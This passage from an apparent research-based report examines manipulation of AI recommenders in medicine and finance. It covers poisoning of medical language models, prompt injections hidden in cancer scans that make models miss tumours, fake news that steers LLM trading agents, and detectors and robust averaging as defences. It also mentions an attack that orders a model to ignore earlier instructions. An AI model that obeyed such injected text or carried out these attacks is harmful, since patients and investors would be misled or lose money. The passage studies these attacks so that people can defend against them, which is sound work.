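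Standard medical tests would not reliably reveal a poisoned model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o scored 80.8% after training on good drug advice and 80.2% after training on harmful advice. Yang and colleagues describe the differences on such tests as negligible. That slightly understates them, because the same two models scored 67.7% and 61.2% on another test, PubMedQA, a gap too large to be explained by chance. But a hospital could not detect this gap, because it would have only the model it bought and no unpoisoned version to compare it with.

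The fine-tuning attack needed a large share of harmful examples. For CT scans and X-rays, its effect kept growing until harmful examples made up about 75% of the training set. A supplier who controls the whole training set could carry out this attack, but someone who slips a few false notes into a hospital's records couldn't.

Much smaller shares can matter when the aim is less specific. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Alber and co-authors in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training text made a language model more likely to write harmful medical advice. In a training set of a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), that share would still be ten million tokens. The experiment counted harmful text in general, which is easier to get from a model than a preference for one company's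 drug.

Hospitals that can inspect a model's weights may have another way to find poisoning. In Yang and colleagues' tests, harmful training left larger values in the part of Llama 3.3 that fine-tuning had changed. Scaling down these values reduced the attack's success on X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but helped less with other tasks. A hospital that only rents access to a model cannot use this method.

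### Instructions hidden in scans

Outsiders can also tamper with images. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and asked four general-purpose models to describe them. They then added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. It appeared in the written prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it, and the text inside images was plainly visible, faint or tiny. They made 594 attacks in all. The models missed this share of the tumours:

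| Model | Without an attack | With an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint and tiny text worked about as well as large text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate with faint text was 14%, lower than without an attack. This suggests that the model often didn't read the faint text and that results from 18 patients vary a good deal by chance.

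This attack requires less access than the one in the browser. Hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics, on a disc or through a shared server, so whoever supplies the file can add text to it. But fewer people have a motive for it. Clusmann and colleagues mention blackmailers, malicious insiders and hostile states. A more ordinary example might be a patient who wants a clean report for a life-insurance application.

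The researchers also tried telling the models to behave ethically, and having a second model check the first one's answer. Neither defence worked for three of the models, but the ethical instruction reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. Every image in the test contained a tumour, so we can't tell whether a model ignored the hidden text or just became more likely to report cancer. In the hiring tests, defences also made models reject honest candidates more often. A hospital testing these defences should therefore include healthy scans and count false alarms.

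Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of obvious tumours, which would rule them out as diagnostic tools. Newer models may be more accurate and more resistant to attack. None of these three studies tested a model released in 2026 or a clinical product as a hospital would install it, with its own record searches, templates and filters. A buyer can ask the vendor to run the same attacks on the exact version it sells.

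### Whether a clinician catches bad advice

Automation bias may weaken the safeguard that vendors often cite in response to such findings, which is that a doctor makes the final decision. The FDA (2026), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, defines this bias as people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. They may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The FDA adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because there is less time to consider other information.

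Goh and colleagues recommend that a clinician approve any high-impact action before the software carries it out. In their example, an assistant drafts changes to a patient's medication but cannot update the medication list. This safeguard is useful because it stops the software from acting alone. But their article is an opinion piece and does not measure how often clinicians would notice manipulated advice. The experiments by Lee and colleagues did not include clinicians, so they do not measure this either.

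The Practice Fusion case provides some evidence that review by professionals may not stop manipulated advice. Licensed professionals wrote every prescription, and the alert still ran for almost three years, though it is not known how many of them ignored it. Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a care programme, described earlier, also found that doctors corrected little of the bias in the software's list.

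A clinician can catch a manipulated recommendation mainly when it looks wrong on its own. Most doctors would question thalidomide for a pregnant woman, but an unnecessary CT scan is harder to spot. GPT-4o recommended one for 64 patients in 100 without an attack and for 90 with the malicious prompt. If the attack added scans without removing any, it caused 26 of those 90 recommendations, but a doctor who looks at one patient can't tell whether that patient's scan is among them. An auditor who compares this month's total with last month's could see the rise.

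Omissions are even harder for a doctor to catch than bad advice. If the software fails to suggest a vaccine or wrongly reports a healthy liver, she has no bad advice to reject. To catch the error, she has to do the work the software was supposed to save her, by remembering the vaccine or looking at the scan herself.

A hospital can measure this before adoption with invented cases. Some doctors decide without the software and others see manipulated advice, including omissions:

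over-reliance = share of wrong decisions with manipulated advice − share without any advice

If doctors choose wrongly in 8% of cases on their own and in 30% with the manipulated advice, the software has raised the error rate by 22 percentage points, even with doctors checking its advice. The hospital can then test whether this increase shrinks when doctors write down their own decision before seeing the advice. The cases should appear at the pace of a normal clinic, because a doctor who has ten minutes per case and knows it is a test will catch more errors than she would on a busy afternoon.

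### What US rules cover

US law treats some decision support software as a medical device and exempts the rest. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance that explains where the agency thinks the boundary lies. Some critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had complained that the 2022 version imposed unnecessary conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January.

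Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

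A model that looks for tumours in scans therefore counts as a device. So does software that advises patients directly, although the FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements where it considers the risk low. Software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because the professional has too little time to check the reasoning. The status of tools that offer only one recommendation used to be unclear. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

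An alert like Practice Fusion's might have qualified for the exemption based on its form alone. It used patient records, addressed professionals and offered a list of options for a decision that was rarely urgent. It would have been most likely to fail the last condition, since a doctor could not review the real reason for the list. But the information the FDA recommends vendors provide under that condition covers the software's purpose, inputs, development and validation, and does not include who paid for it. The guidance also states that it does not address labelling requirements for decision support software distributed by or for a drug company.

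The recommendation that comes closest to addressing tampering is that the software should tell the professional about missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. This would help with a garbled laboratory result, but a forged research summary in fluent English looks like ordinary input. Lee and colleagues criticize both the FDA's and Europe's rules for not requiring tests against deliberate attacks. That criticism is too broad for Europe, because the EU AI Act has a rule on resisting manipulation.

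Prosecutors dealt with Practice Fusion under a different law, the Anti-Kickback Statute. It forbids payments for recommending goods or services that federal health programmes may pay for, so it applies whether or not the software is a medical device. The settlement also requires an independent organisation to review and approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it, but this requirement applies only to that company.

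A hospital can ask its own vendor for the same protection. The contract can require the vendor to name the sponsor of every recommendation, record each change to alerts and hidden prompts, and let an independent clinician inspect both. Federal transparency rules for health-record software are under revision in 2026, so a hospital that wants these disclosures is safer writing them into the contract than assuming the final rules will require them.

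## Finance: manipulated product rankings, investment advice and trading signals

Purdue paid for a place in a menu of treatments, and lenders can buy places in a ranking of loans in much the same way. Finance also offers outsiders a kind of profit that hiring and health don't. Someone who can predict how trading software will react to a false report can buy or sell shares before publishing it. The people who can manipulate a financial recommender, and the people who lose, depend on its use:

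| Use | Who can most easily manipulate it | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison site that ranks loans or cards | The operator and the lenders that pay it | Borrowers, and lenders that don't pay |
| Adviser that recommends a portfolio | The operator, a salesperson, or anyone who can change what the software knows about the client | The saver |
| Agent that turns news into trades | Anyone who can publish where the agent reads | The account holder, and other investors if the price moves |

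### Student-loan rankings for sale

The website LendEDU compared student loans, personal loans and credit cards, and called its information objective and unbiased. In early 2020 the FTC alleged that it sold higher positions and ratings to the companies it ranked. Kelley Drye's *New FTC Settlement Targets Fake Ratings and Reviews* says the order depended on how much each company paid per click. deBanked's *Lender Ranking Website Accused By FTC Of Misleading Rankings* describes emails in which two executives discussed the price of first place with a company, and a contract that promised a lender a place "no lower than position three". Under such a contract, the lender would stay in the top three even if five competitors offered lower rates.

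LendEDU's paid rankings also reached people who had never visited its site. Mondaq quotes the complaint's example of a Google search for the best student loan refinancing companies, where LendEDU's picks appeared in a highlighted box that nobody had paid Google to show. Google's search system had therefore used a manipulated ranking as an input. The FTC also alleged that LendEDU's employees, their families and other associates had written or made up 90% of the company's 126 Trustpilot reviews, all with five stars.

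After learning of the investigation, LendEDU added a notice that payments might affect its ratings, but the FTC considered the notice insufficient. The company settled for $350,000. The final order, as the FTC describes it, forbids LendEDU to misrepresent how objective its rankings are or how payments influence them, but doesn't forbid paid placement itself. Neither announcement includes an estimate of how much more borrowers paid because of the rankings.

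An operator can produce the same result without selling a position to anyone. Suppose it trains its ranker to maximise revenue:

expected revenue = chance of a click × payment per click

Suppose a ranker scores each lender by multiplying what the lender pays by the chance of a click. A lender that pays $30 and has a 4% chance of a click scores $1.20. Another lender is cheaper for borrowers, but it pays $8 and has a 10% chance of a click, so it scores $0.80. The ranker puts the first lender on top, and no contract or email shows that anybody decided to steer borrowers towards it.

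### Auditing commission against cost

To detect steering, an auditor needs each offer's position, the commission it pays, and its total cost to the borrower. The cost has to be for the same borrower, amount and repayment period throughout, since an advertised rate may apply only to people with excellent credit. In this invented example, the cost is the interest and fees over the life of the loan:

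| Position | Lender | Cost to the borrower | Commission per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $6,900 | $30 |
| 2 | B | $6,100 | $22 |
| 3 | C | $6,400 | $18 |
| 4 | D | $5,600 | $8 |
| 5 | E | $5,900 | $5 |

The informative pairs are those in which the cheaper loan pays the lower commission, because there the operator's interest conflicts with the borrower's. The auditor calculates

steering rate = conflicting pairs with the costlier loan on top ÷ all conflicting pairs

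The five lenders form ten pairs. Eight of these pairs conflict, and the site ranks the more expensive loan higher in all eight. Ranking the loans by cost would give a steering rate of zero.

A high rate is a reason to investigate further but isn't proof, because Lender A might accept people whom D refuses, or process applications faster. The auditor can check this by setting all commissions to the same amount in a private copy of the ranker and running it again. If the order changes, commission was influencing it. This test fails if the developers trained the model on past revenue, because the model may have learned which lenders pay well without receiving the commission as an input. The auditor then has to retrain it on a target that excludes revenue. She should also search for cheap lenders that the site leaves out, since comparing positions won't reveal them.

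The harm to borrowers can be far larger than the operator's gain. Suppose half of all borrowers choose the first loan, whichever it is, and 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% choose the others in order. The average borrower then pays $6,485, which is $605 more than if the site ranked loans by cost. The operator earns about $11.55 more per borrower.

### Investment advice that depends on one answer

Financial advisers should consider a client's whole situation when recommending a portfolio. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether language models do this. They generated 1,000 fictional clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently, which let the researchers isolate the effect of each characteristic. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products, once without web search and once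 with it.

For each type of investment, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the recommended percentage from the client's characteristics. They converted the importance of each characteristic into a share s of the total and calculated

feature concentration = sum of all the s²

If five characteristics matter equally, the result is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one has 80% of the weight and the other four have 5% each, the result is 0.65. A value of 1 means that only one characteristic matters.

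For GPT-4o's recommendations on shares, the concentration was 0.78, and the simple model explained 88% of the variation between clients. The client's stated risk tolerance was the dominant characteristic, accounting for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight in most of the models, while income hardly mattered. The GPT-5.4 models were less extreme, and the largest of them spread the weight most evenly.

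Ross and Lo argue that a decision depending almost entirely on one answer cannot be right for every client, though they don't claim to know the right portfolio for each. The argument is convincing for the date when the client needs the money, which should clearly affect how much risk she takes. It is weaker for income, which perhaps should affect how much she invests more than how she divides it. Some of the fictional clients have combinations of characteristics that are rare in real life, and all four models come from one company.

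Choosing a portfolio only from a client's stated risk tolerance is a robustness failure even if nobody manipulates anything. A 30-year-old saving for retirement and a 64-year-old who needs the money next year may both tick "aggressive". If both get a portfolio with 80% in shares and share prices fall by 30%, each loses 24%, but only the younger one has decades to recover. A client who misunderstands the question, or answers it after a good month on the stock market, can also end up with an unsuitable portfolio.

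A manipulator could also learn from this result which input to change. Altering the client's income in the records would have little effect, but a salesperson who coaches her through the risk question could shift most of her savings. A firm that earns more on share funds could do the same by wording the question to encourage bold answers. A note about the client's appetite for risk in an assistant's memory, where financial websites have already tried to place text, might have a similar effect. However, changing this answer moves money between types of investment, and getting a particular fund recommended may require a different method. Ross and Lo kept the menu fixed and didn't test that.

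Web search cut GPT-4o's concentration by 65% for cash and savings but raised it by 16% for shares. It also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients. For the largest model, average similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means that all clients get identical portfolios. Two other language models compared the largest model's explanations with and without web search. They usually rated those written with web search as more specific and thorough, and seldom as less relevant to the client. An operator who judged personalisation by reading the explanations might therefore think it had improved when the portfolios had in fact become more alike.

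A better test changes one answer at a time and measures how much of the portfolio moves:

share moved = ½ × sum of the absolute changes in each product's percentage

A change from 60% shares and 40% bonds to 80% shares and 20% bonds moves 20% of the portfolio. If changing the risk tolerance from "moderate" to "aggressive" moves 45% of the portfolio, but shortening the investment period from thirty years to one moves only 3%, the operator can tell that the recommendation responds too little to the investment period, even without knowing the ideal portfolio.

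### False news and trading agents

Unlike advisers, trading agents act on their own recommendations. Retail customers can already connect them to brokerage accounts, and Robinhood alone reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on agents that each had $5,000 to trade about 100 large US stocks, including technology stocks. The tests used a backtest, which replays historical prices, here from one October, as if they were live. Several of the attacks require access to the operator's systems, such as the file that records what the agent owns or the server that supplies its prices. The fake-news attack needs less access because it replaces only the news and social-media text that the agent receives.

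An agent that chooses its own tools and steps earned 7.81% over the month without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fake news. With fake news it still made money, but about $316 less on $5,000 than with genuine news. A single month is too short to separate the effect of the attack from luck, and the backtest left out trading fees.

The agent took large risks even with genuine news, putting up to 80% of its money into one stock. A second agent, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with fake news and never put more than 19% into one stock. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to this structure, not to any ability to recognise false reports. The comparison doesn't include a run of the second agent without fake news, so readers can't tell from it how much the attack reduced that agent's return.

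A weaker attacker can still change most decisions. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026), the attacker can only post text in public and knows nothing about the agent's model or instructions. The main agent is a short program that prompts GPT-4o-mini to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks. Text containing instructions to the model changed 14% of its decisions, while fabricated news and market data changed 62%. An agent instructed to trade on news is supposed to use news reports, but that instruction gives it no reason to follow a stranger's commands.

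These rates count any change in the action or the number of shares, including changes the attacker may not have wanted. In further tests using invented company and market events, 87% of the changes went in the intended direction. None of 150 repeated runs without false news produced a different decision, so chance variation doesn't explain the results. The rate varied from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, so testing only one stock could easily give the wrong impression.

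The agent checked which company a report was about but not whether the report was true. False news about a different company changed only 7% of its decisions. Removing the outward signs of credibility from one false report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Adding up to 240 general market headlines made no difference to the success rate of another false report, but the researchers didn't test genuine reports that contradicted it.

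The way a tester presents a false item can change how robust a model appears. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored all the false items when the software marked them as adversarial, but changed 46% of its decisions when they looked like ordinary headlines. When the items looked like headlines, four models from three companies changed between 46% and 72% of their decisions. Wang and Saxena selected the 12 strongest event reports for this comparison, so typical rates would probably be lower. In a separate test with labelled items, GPT-5, a more expensive model that reasons before answering, changed its decision in 45% of cases.

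### From a changed decision to a lost dollar

A changed decision doesn't always cost the account holder money. Wang and Saxena also ran their agent through two months of historical prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its own and the option to borrow as much again. A single false report made almost no difference to the final balance. Repeated false reports had these average effects:

| Direction of the false reports | Average change in the final balance | Range across the six stocks |
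|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +$1,309 | −$698 to +$4,904 |
| Unfavourable | −$309 | −$799 to +$353 |

The agents that received favourable reports made more money because most of these stocks happened to rise. Micron accounts for much of the average gain, which falls to $590 without it. The manipulation still exposed the account holders to more risk, since the largest fall in their balance during the period grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points. An operator who looks for manipulation only in accounts with poor returns would miss these cases.

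A backtest also can't show whether the agents would move the market, because the historical price stays the same however much they buy or sell. Wang and Saxena estimate that each false report caused an agent to trade about $16,000 of stock. If 1,500 such agents (1% of the number of accounts Robinhood reported) reacted to one false report, they would place $24 million of orders. That is little compared with a day's trading in Apple, but it could overwhelm the market for a small company's shares.

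*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, September 2026) studies price movements in a simulated market where orders affect the price. Wang and Saxena first tested how three current language models managed a single holding, and all three sold all of it after one fake headline. They then simulated hundreds of agents that behaved the same way. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

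The simulated agents could also make a crash worse without an attacker. When 400 of them used a model that sells as prices fall, a decline the size of the 2010 US "flash crash" deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline.

The figure of 400 agents is not a forecast for a real exchange, where the effect would depend on how much the agents owned and how many other investors were ready to buy. The three main experiments measure different things:

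| Study | Market | What the attacker could do | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Replay of one month's prices | Replace the agent's news | Return of 5.26% instead of 11.59% |
| Wang and Saxena, October | Single decisions, and a replay of two months' prices | Post in public | 62% of decisions changed; mixed profits and losses |
| Wang and Saxena, September | Simulation in which orders move prices | Get one fake headline to the agents | A crash in every run with 400 agents |

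None of them traded in a real market, but false reports moved real prices long before language models could trade. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. No one has yet measured how much trading agents would add to such a fall.

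The September paper also examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, some of which developers copy. None was described as both recording where a news item came from and checking it against other sources before trading. Seven teams had published their code, and none of these programs had a limit on losses or holdings that was enforced outside the language model. The ratings involve judgement, since an automated assessment disagreed with the researchers on 53% of them. It is easier to verify that published code lacks a limit, although a commercial broker may add its own.

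### Why false signals are more profitable in finance

A seller who buys fake reviews has to wait for customers and then deliver a product. An attacker in a financial market can take the profit directly:

profit = number of shares × (selling price − buying price) − costs

Suppose an attacker buys 20,000 shares of a thinly traded company at $5.00. A false report pushes the price up by 4% for ten minutes, and he sells at $5.20. He makes $4,000 before costs, and a correction published an hour later would be too late to prevent this. Amazon, by comparison, took more than 100 days on average to delete fake reviews. This attacker needs capital and a brokerage account, which the attacker in the October experiments doesn't have. He also risks a loss if the agents don't react, and his trades leave a record that investigators can match with the time of the post.

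The gain from manipulation grows when many systems make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of selling wrongly on any day. If their mistakes are independent, about 50 agents sell wrongly each day and prices barely move. If they all use the same model and the same news, all 1,000 sell wrongly together on about one day in twenty. Both cases average 50 mistakes a day, but only the second can cause a crash.

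Some evidence suggests that language models are closer to the second case. The September paper cites a study in which ten models forecasting in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. It also cites simulations in which more capable models traded more similarly. An operator that switches to a better model may therefore make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common with its competitors.

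Financial data imposes some limits on attackers. A false balance sheet, for example, has to add up, so checking the totals will catch careless forgeries. But *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, includes changes to company reports that keep the accounts consistent, and so pass this check, yet still reverse a model's prediction.

### Duties on rankings, advice and trades

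In the United States, the rules for comparison sites come mainly from general consumer law. The FTC brought the LendEDU case under its power to act against deceptive practices. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter wrote at the time that she feared it was becoming common for seemingly neutral rankings to reflect payments.

In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lending, issued a circular that went further. Under the circular, as quoted by the Online Lenders Alliance (2025), a trade body, it could be abusive for a site's operator to steer people towards a product because of the operator's commission. Claims such as "best" offers could be evidence that users relied on the site to act in their interest. The CFPB withdrew the circular and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It also announced that it would reduce its enforcement,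 and noted that the FTC and the states have overlapping powers.

The withdrawal removed an interpretation but did not change the law. The FTC or a state attorney general can still act against a site that hides payments, but the site has less specific guidance on what counts as steering. The CFPB's 2023 opinion on mortgage comparison sites and payments to their operators, listed in Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, was not among the 13 advisory opinions withdrawn that day.

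Investment advice is subject to stricter duties. Under Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in June 2020, a US broker who makes a recommendation to a retail customer must have a reasonable basis to believe that it suits that customer's circumstances, and must not put the firm's interests first. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on predictive analytics that would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so the general duties apply to such software, with no specific test for it.

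The EU's MiFID II directive requires firms that give investment advice to ask about the client's knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and tolerance for risk, and to recommend only what is suitable. They must also prevent or manage conflicts of interest, and an adviser who claims to be independent may not keep commissions from product providers. Using automated software doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for suitability. A firm could collect all these answers and still fail to meet the suitability requirement if its software bases the portfolio on only one of them. The test by Ross and Lo can reveal this problem.

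These duties apply to regulated firms. They may also cover a general chatbot that a saver asks to suggest a portfolio, depending on who provides it and how, so an operator should get legal advice before assuming its product is exempt.

US and EU laws against market manipulation already prohibit spreading false news to profit from a price change. Controls on the software that reacts to the news are less developed. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. This stops a trading agent from trading far more than its account allows, but not from selling everything it owns because of a fake headline. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about AI trading agents, including how the agency would deal with correlated decisions and herding.

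## Choosing safeguards and knowing their limits

A broker's limit on order size works even if a false headline prompted the order. Most other safeguards act earlier, by keeping false data out, detecting it, or reducing its effect on the ranking. An operator should judge all of these safeguards against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. For example, a seller whose fake reviews keep getting removed will soon look for another way to place them.

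### Limiting who can write

An operator can require proof of identity to open an account, a purchase before a rating, or a waiting period before a new account's clicks count. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, consider asking each user for a credit card number to limit fake identities. They point out that on a service that takes no payments, this would intrude on privacy and drive users away. They also consider learning only from purchases, which are more likely to be genuine than page views but much rarer.

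The seller in the earlier example paid $20 per review and would have lost money at anything above $32, so a check that added $15 to the cost of each account would stop him. The same check would barely reduce the profit of a mortgage broker who earns $2,000 per borrower. Proof of purchase also offers limited protection, since Amazon sellers got around it by refunding their reviewers. In health care, a clinic that wants better ratings may also certify who has been a patient, so it is safer to get the proof from someone with nothing to gain, such as an insurer.

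These limits also burden honest newcomers, and in a small system they can make the ratings less reliable. Suppose a clinic directory would receive 100 honest ratings and 10 fake ones without an identity check, so 9% would be fake. The check stops three of the fakes but deters 40 honest patients. Seven of the remaining 67 ratings are fake, or 10%, so the data is slightly worse. People without a bank card or official documents are the most likely to give up, and the clinics that serve them end up with the fewest ratings.

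A waiting period gives the operator time to notice a burst of new accounts. An attacker can respond by opening accounts months ahead. A week's delay does little harm to a book recommender, but a job vacancy may close before the delay ends.

For assistants that search the web, the equivalent is a list of approved sources. It blocks a page published yesterday on a new domain, but also leaves out a new clinic or a small lender with the best rate. Approved sites may carry comments or sponsored articles, so the operator should approve particular kinds of page rather than whole domains.

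### Detecting fake profiles and coordinated groups

A detector of fake profiles flags accounts that differ from honest ones, for example because they rate many items in an hour or disagree with everyone about a single product. Developers usually train it on known or simulated fakes, and it may miss fakes of another kind. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the detector GraphRfi on fake profiles with random filler items. They tested it on check-ins by about 30,000 users of Gowalla, with 1% fake users who promoted five unpopular venues. They measured the average share of real users who saw each target venue in their top fifty recommendations.

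With the LightGCN model, the detector cut this share from 0.23% to 0.10% when the fake profiles had random fillers. Against bandwagon profiles, which rate popular items, the share was 0.64% without the detector and 0.71% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. A filter that removed clicks inconsistent with the rest of an account's history halved the effect of the random profiles but almost doubled that of the optimised attack by Tang and colleagues, from 0.72% to 1.30%. One likely reason is that optimised profiles fit the data well, so the filter kept them and removed unusual but honest clicks.

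Other detectors look for groups of accounts that rated the same items. If every account rates 20 of 10,000 items at random, two accounts share 0.04 items on average, so ten accounts that all rated the same five obscure clinics stand out. Members of a patients' support group or fans who coordinate their playlists might honestly produce the same pattern. An attacker can avoid it by giving each account different filler items or using fewer accounts. Mao and colleagues increased a target's exposure when only 0.05% of users, or one in 2,000, were fake, which leaves only a small group to detect.

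Because detectors make mistakes, the operator can reduce a suspicious account's weight instead of closing it. An innocent user then loses less, and the attacker learns less about which fake accounts the detector found. A second detector helps only if it checks for something different. Two detectors that each miss 20% of fakes would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but could still miss 20% if both missed the same fakes.

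### Detecting altered item text

*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) presents a detector for product titles and business names altered to promote an item in an LLM-based recommender. During training, a language model receives pairs of texts, one original and one manipulated, and predicts which was manipulated. After every three mistakes, GPT-5 compares the misclassified pairs and revises a written list of rules. GPT-5 then checks new titles using the rules and the three most similar labelled examples, and gives reasons for each verdict.

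The manipulated texts contained typing errors, stray punctuation, synonyms, added praise or a complete rewrite by a chatbot. Half of the test examples were manipulated:

| Data | Detector | Manipulated texts found | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon musical instruments | GuardAgent | 88% | 3% |
| Amazon musical instruments | Language model with similar examples, no rules | 79% | 5% |
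| Amazon musical instruments | Perplexity | 2% | 1% |
| Yelp businesses | GuardAgent | 68% | 1% |
| Yelp businesses | Language model with similar examples, no rules | 65% | 4% |
| Yelp businesses | Perplexity | 1% | 1% |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. It picks out gibberish but is nearly useless against fluent advertising.

GuardAgent's false-alarm rate is low, but most real titles are honest, so most of its flags could still be wrong. If 1% of Amazon titles were manipulated, about 77% of its flags would be false alarms, by the same calculation as for résumés. It was worst at detecting manipulation that used synonyms, probably because honest titles also vary in wording.

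Yang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent on DrunkAgent, a kind of attack it hadn't been trained on, and it found every case with almost no false alarms. But the DrunkAgent text they print is easy to recognise because it contains rows of exclamation marks and an order to ignore earlier instructions. They did not test an attacker who had read GuardAgent's rules and could reword a title until it passed a similar detector. GuardAgent also checks a title's wording but not its facts, so it may miss a false title written plainly or flag a true one that sounds enthusiastic.

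### Averages that a few fakes cannot move

An operator can limit the effect of fakes without identifying them. In the earlier example, ten neighbours all gave an item a 2, and four fake profiles that displaced four of them raised the mean to 3.2. The median, the middle value once the ratings are in order, does not change until half the neighbours are fake:

| Fake neighbours out of ten | Mean | Median |
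|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

The median stays at 2 here because the honest neighbours agree. If the six remaining neighbours had given the item 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, their median would be 2, but adding four fakes would raise the median to 3. Fakes in the minority cannot push the median past the highest honest rating. An attacker who knows this will try to fill more than half the places, which takes two accounts where only three neighbours have rated an item. With six fakes, the median is further off than the mean.

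Robust averages, such as the median, also discard honest minority ratings. If seven patients rate a drug 5 and three rate it 1 after a serious reaction, the mean is 3.8 and the median is 5. A film service can tolerate this, but a hospital should keep reports of harm out of the average and count them separately.

### Making accounts earn their influence

Paul Resnick's GroupLens had relied on readers having no reason to rate dishonestly. With Rahul Sami, he later designed a method that doesn't. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, call it the influence limiter. For each account, the software records how far its ratings moved the predictions made for a certain user, and whether they brought those predictions closer to the ratings that the user later gave. It then applies this limit:

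most harm an account can do with its next rating = c/n + its total contribution so far

Here n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, and c is the total damage the operator will accept from them, measured as added prediction error.

Suppose the operator accepts a total of 5 stars of added error from 100 fake accounts, so each new account starts with a limit of 0.05 stars. The software predicts that Ana will give a clinic 3 stars. A newcomer's rating would raise the prediction to 3.6, but the limit allows only 3.05. Ana later gives the clinic 4 stars, so the newcomer's rating has reduced the error by 0.05, and the newcomer's limit rises to 0.10. If each further rating is as helpful as the limit allows, the limit doubles each time. After four ratings in total it is 0.80, enough to allow a change of 0.6 stars.

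If the operator wanted to withstand 10,000 fakes with the same total damage, each account would start at 0.0005 stars and need eleven helpful ratings to reach that point. An honest newcomer therefore needs seven more ratings when the system tolerates a hundred times as many fakes. Resnick and Sami prove that, in general, the information the limiter discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c. No other method with the same protection can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because at first the software can't distinguish a well-informed rater from a lucky guesser. They also show that any system that could withstand an unlimited number of fakes would have to discard everything honest raters contribute, so some limit on opening accounts is unavoidable.

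An adaptive attacker can gain influence by submitting accurate ratings, then use it to submit a false one. The bound still holds, because the accurate ratings improved the predictions by almost as much as the false one harms them. But the bound applies to the total error across all items, so small improvements for fifty well-known clinics can offset a large error about one dangerous clinic. The bound also covers only the immediate change in a prediction. Resnick and Sami warn that a rating can also distort how the software interprets later ratings, and that an attacker can easily work out how to do this.

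The limiter also needs users to later rate what the system recommended. That works for restaurants because people eat out often and know at once whether they liked the meal. But a patient chooses a surgeon once, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done, so even honest raters would earn influence very slowly there.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) presents a related guarantee for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case loss for each honest user doesn't depend on how many users there are, and the guarantee holds at the same time for groups with incompatible tastes. But it applies to decisions about whom to trust, not to the order of a list.

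### Methods that correct themselves as a user rates more

Yan and Van Roy ask which forms of collaborative filtering resist manipulation by design. They prove a bound for methods that they call linear. Such a method predicts with a weighted mixture of what it would learn from the honest data alone and what it would learn from the manipulated data alone. As a user rates more products, the honest part predicts those ratings better, so its weight grows. The bound is

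distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln( 1/(1 − r) )

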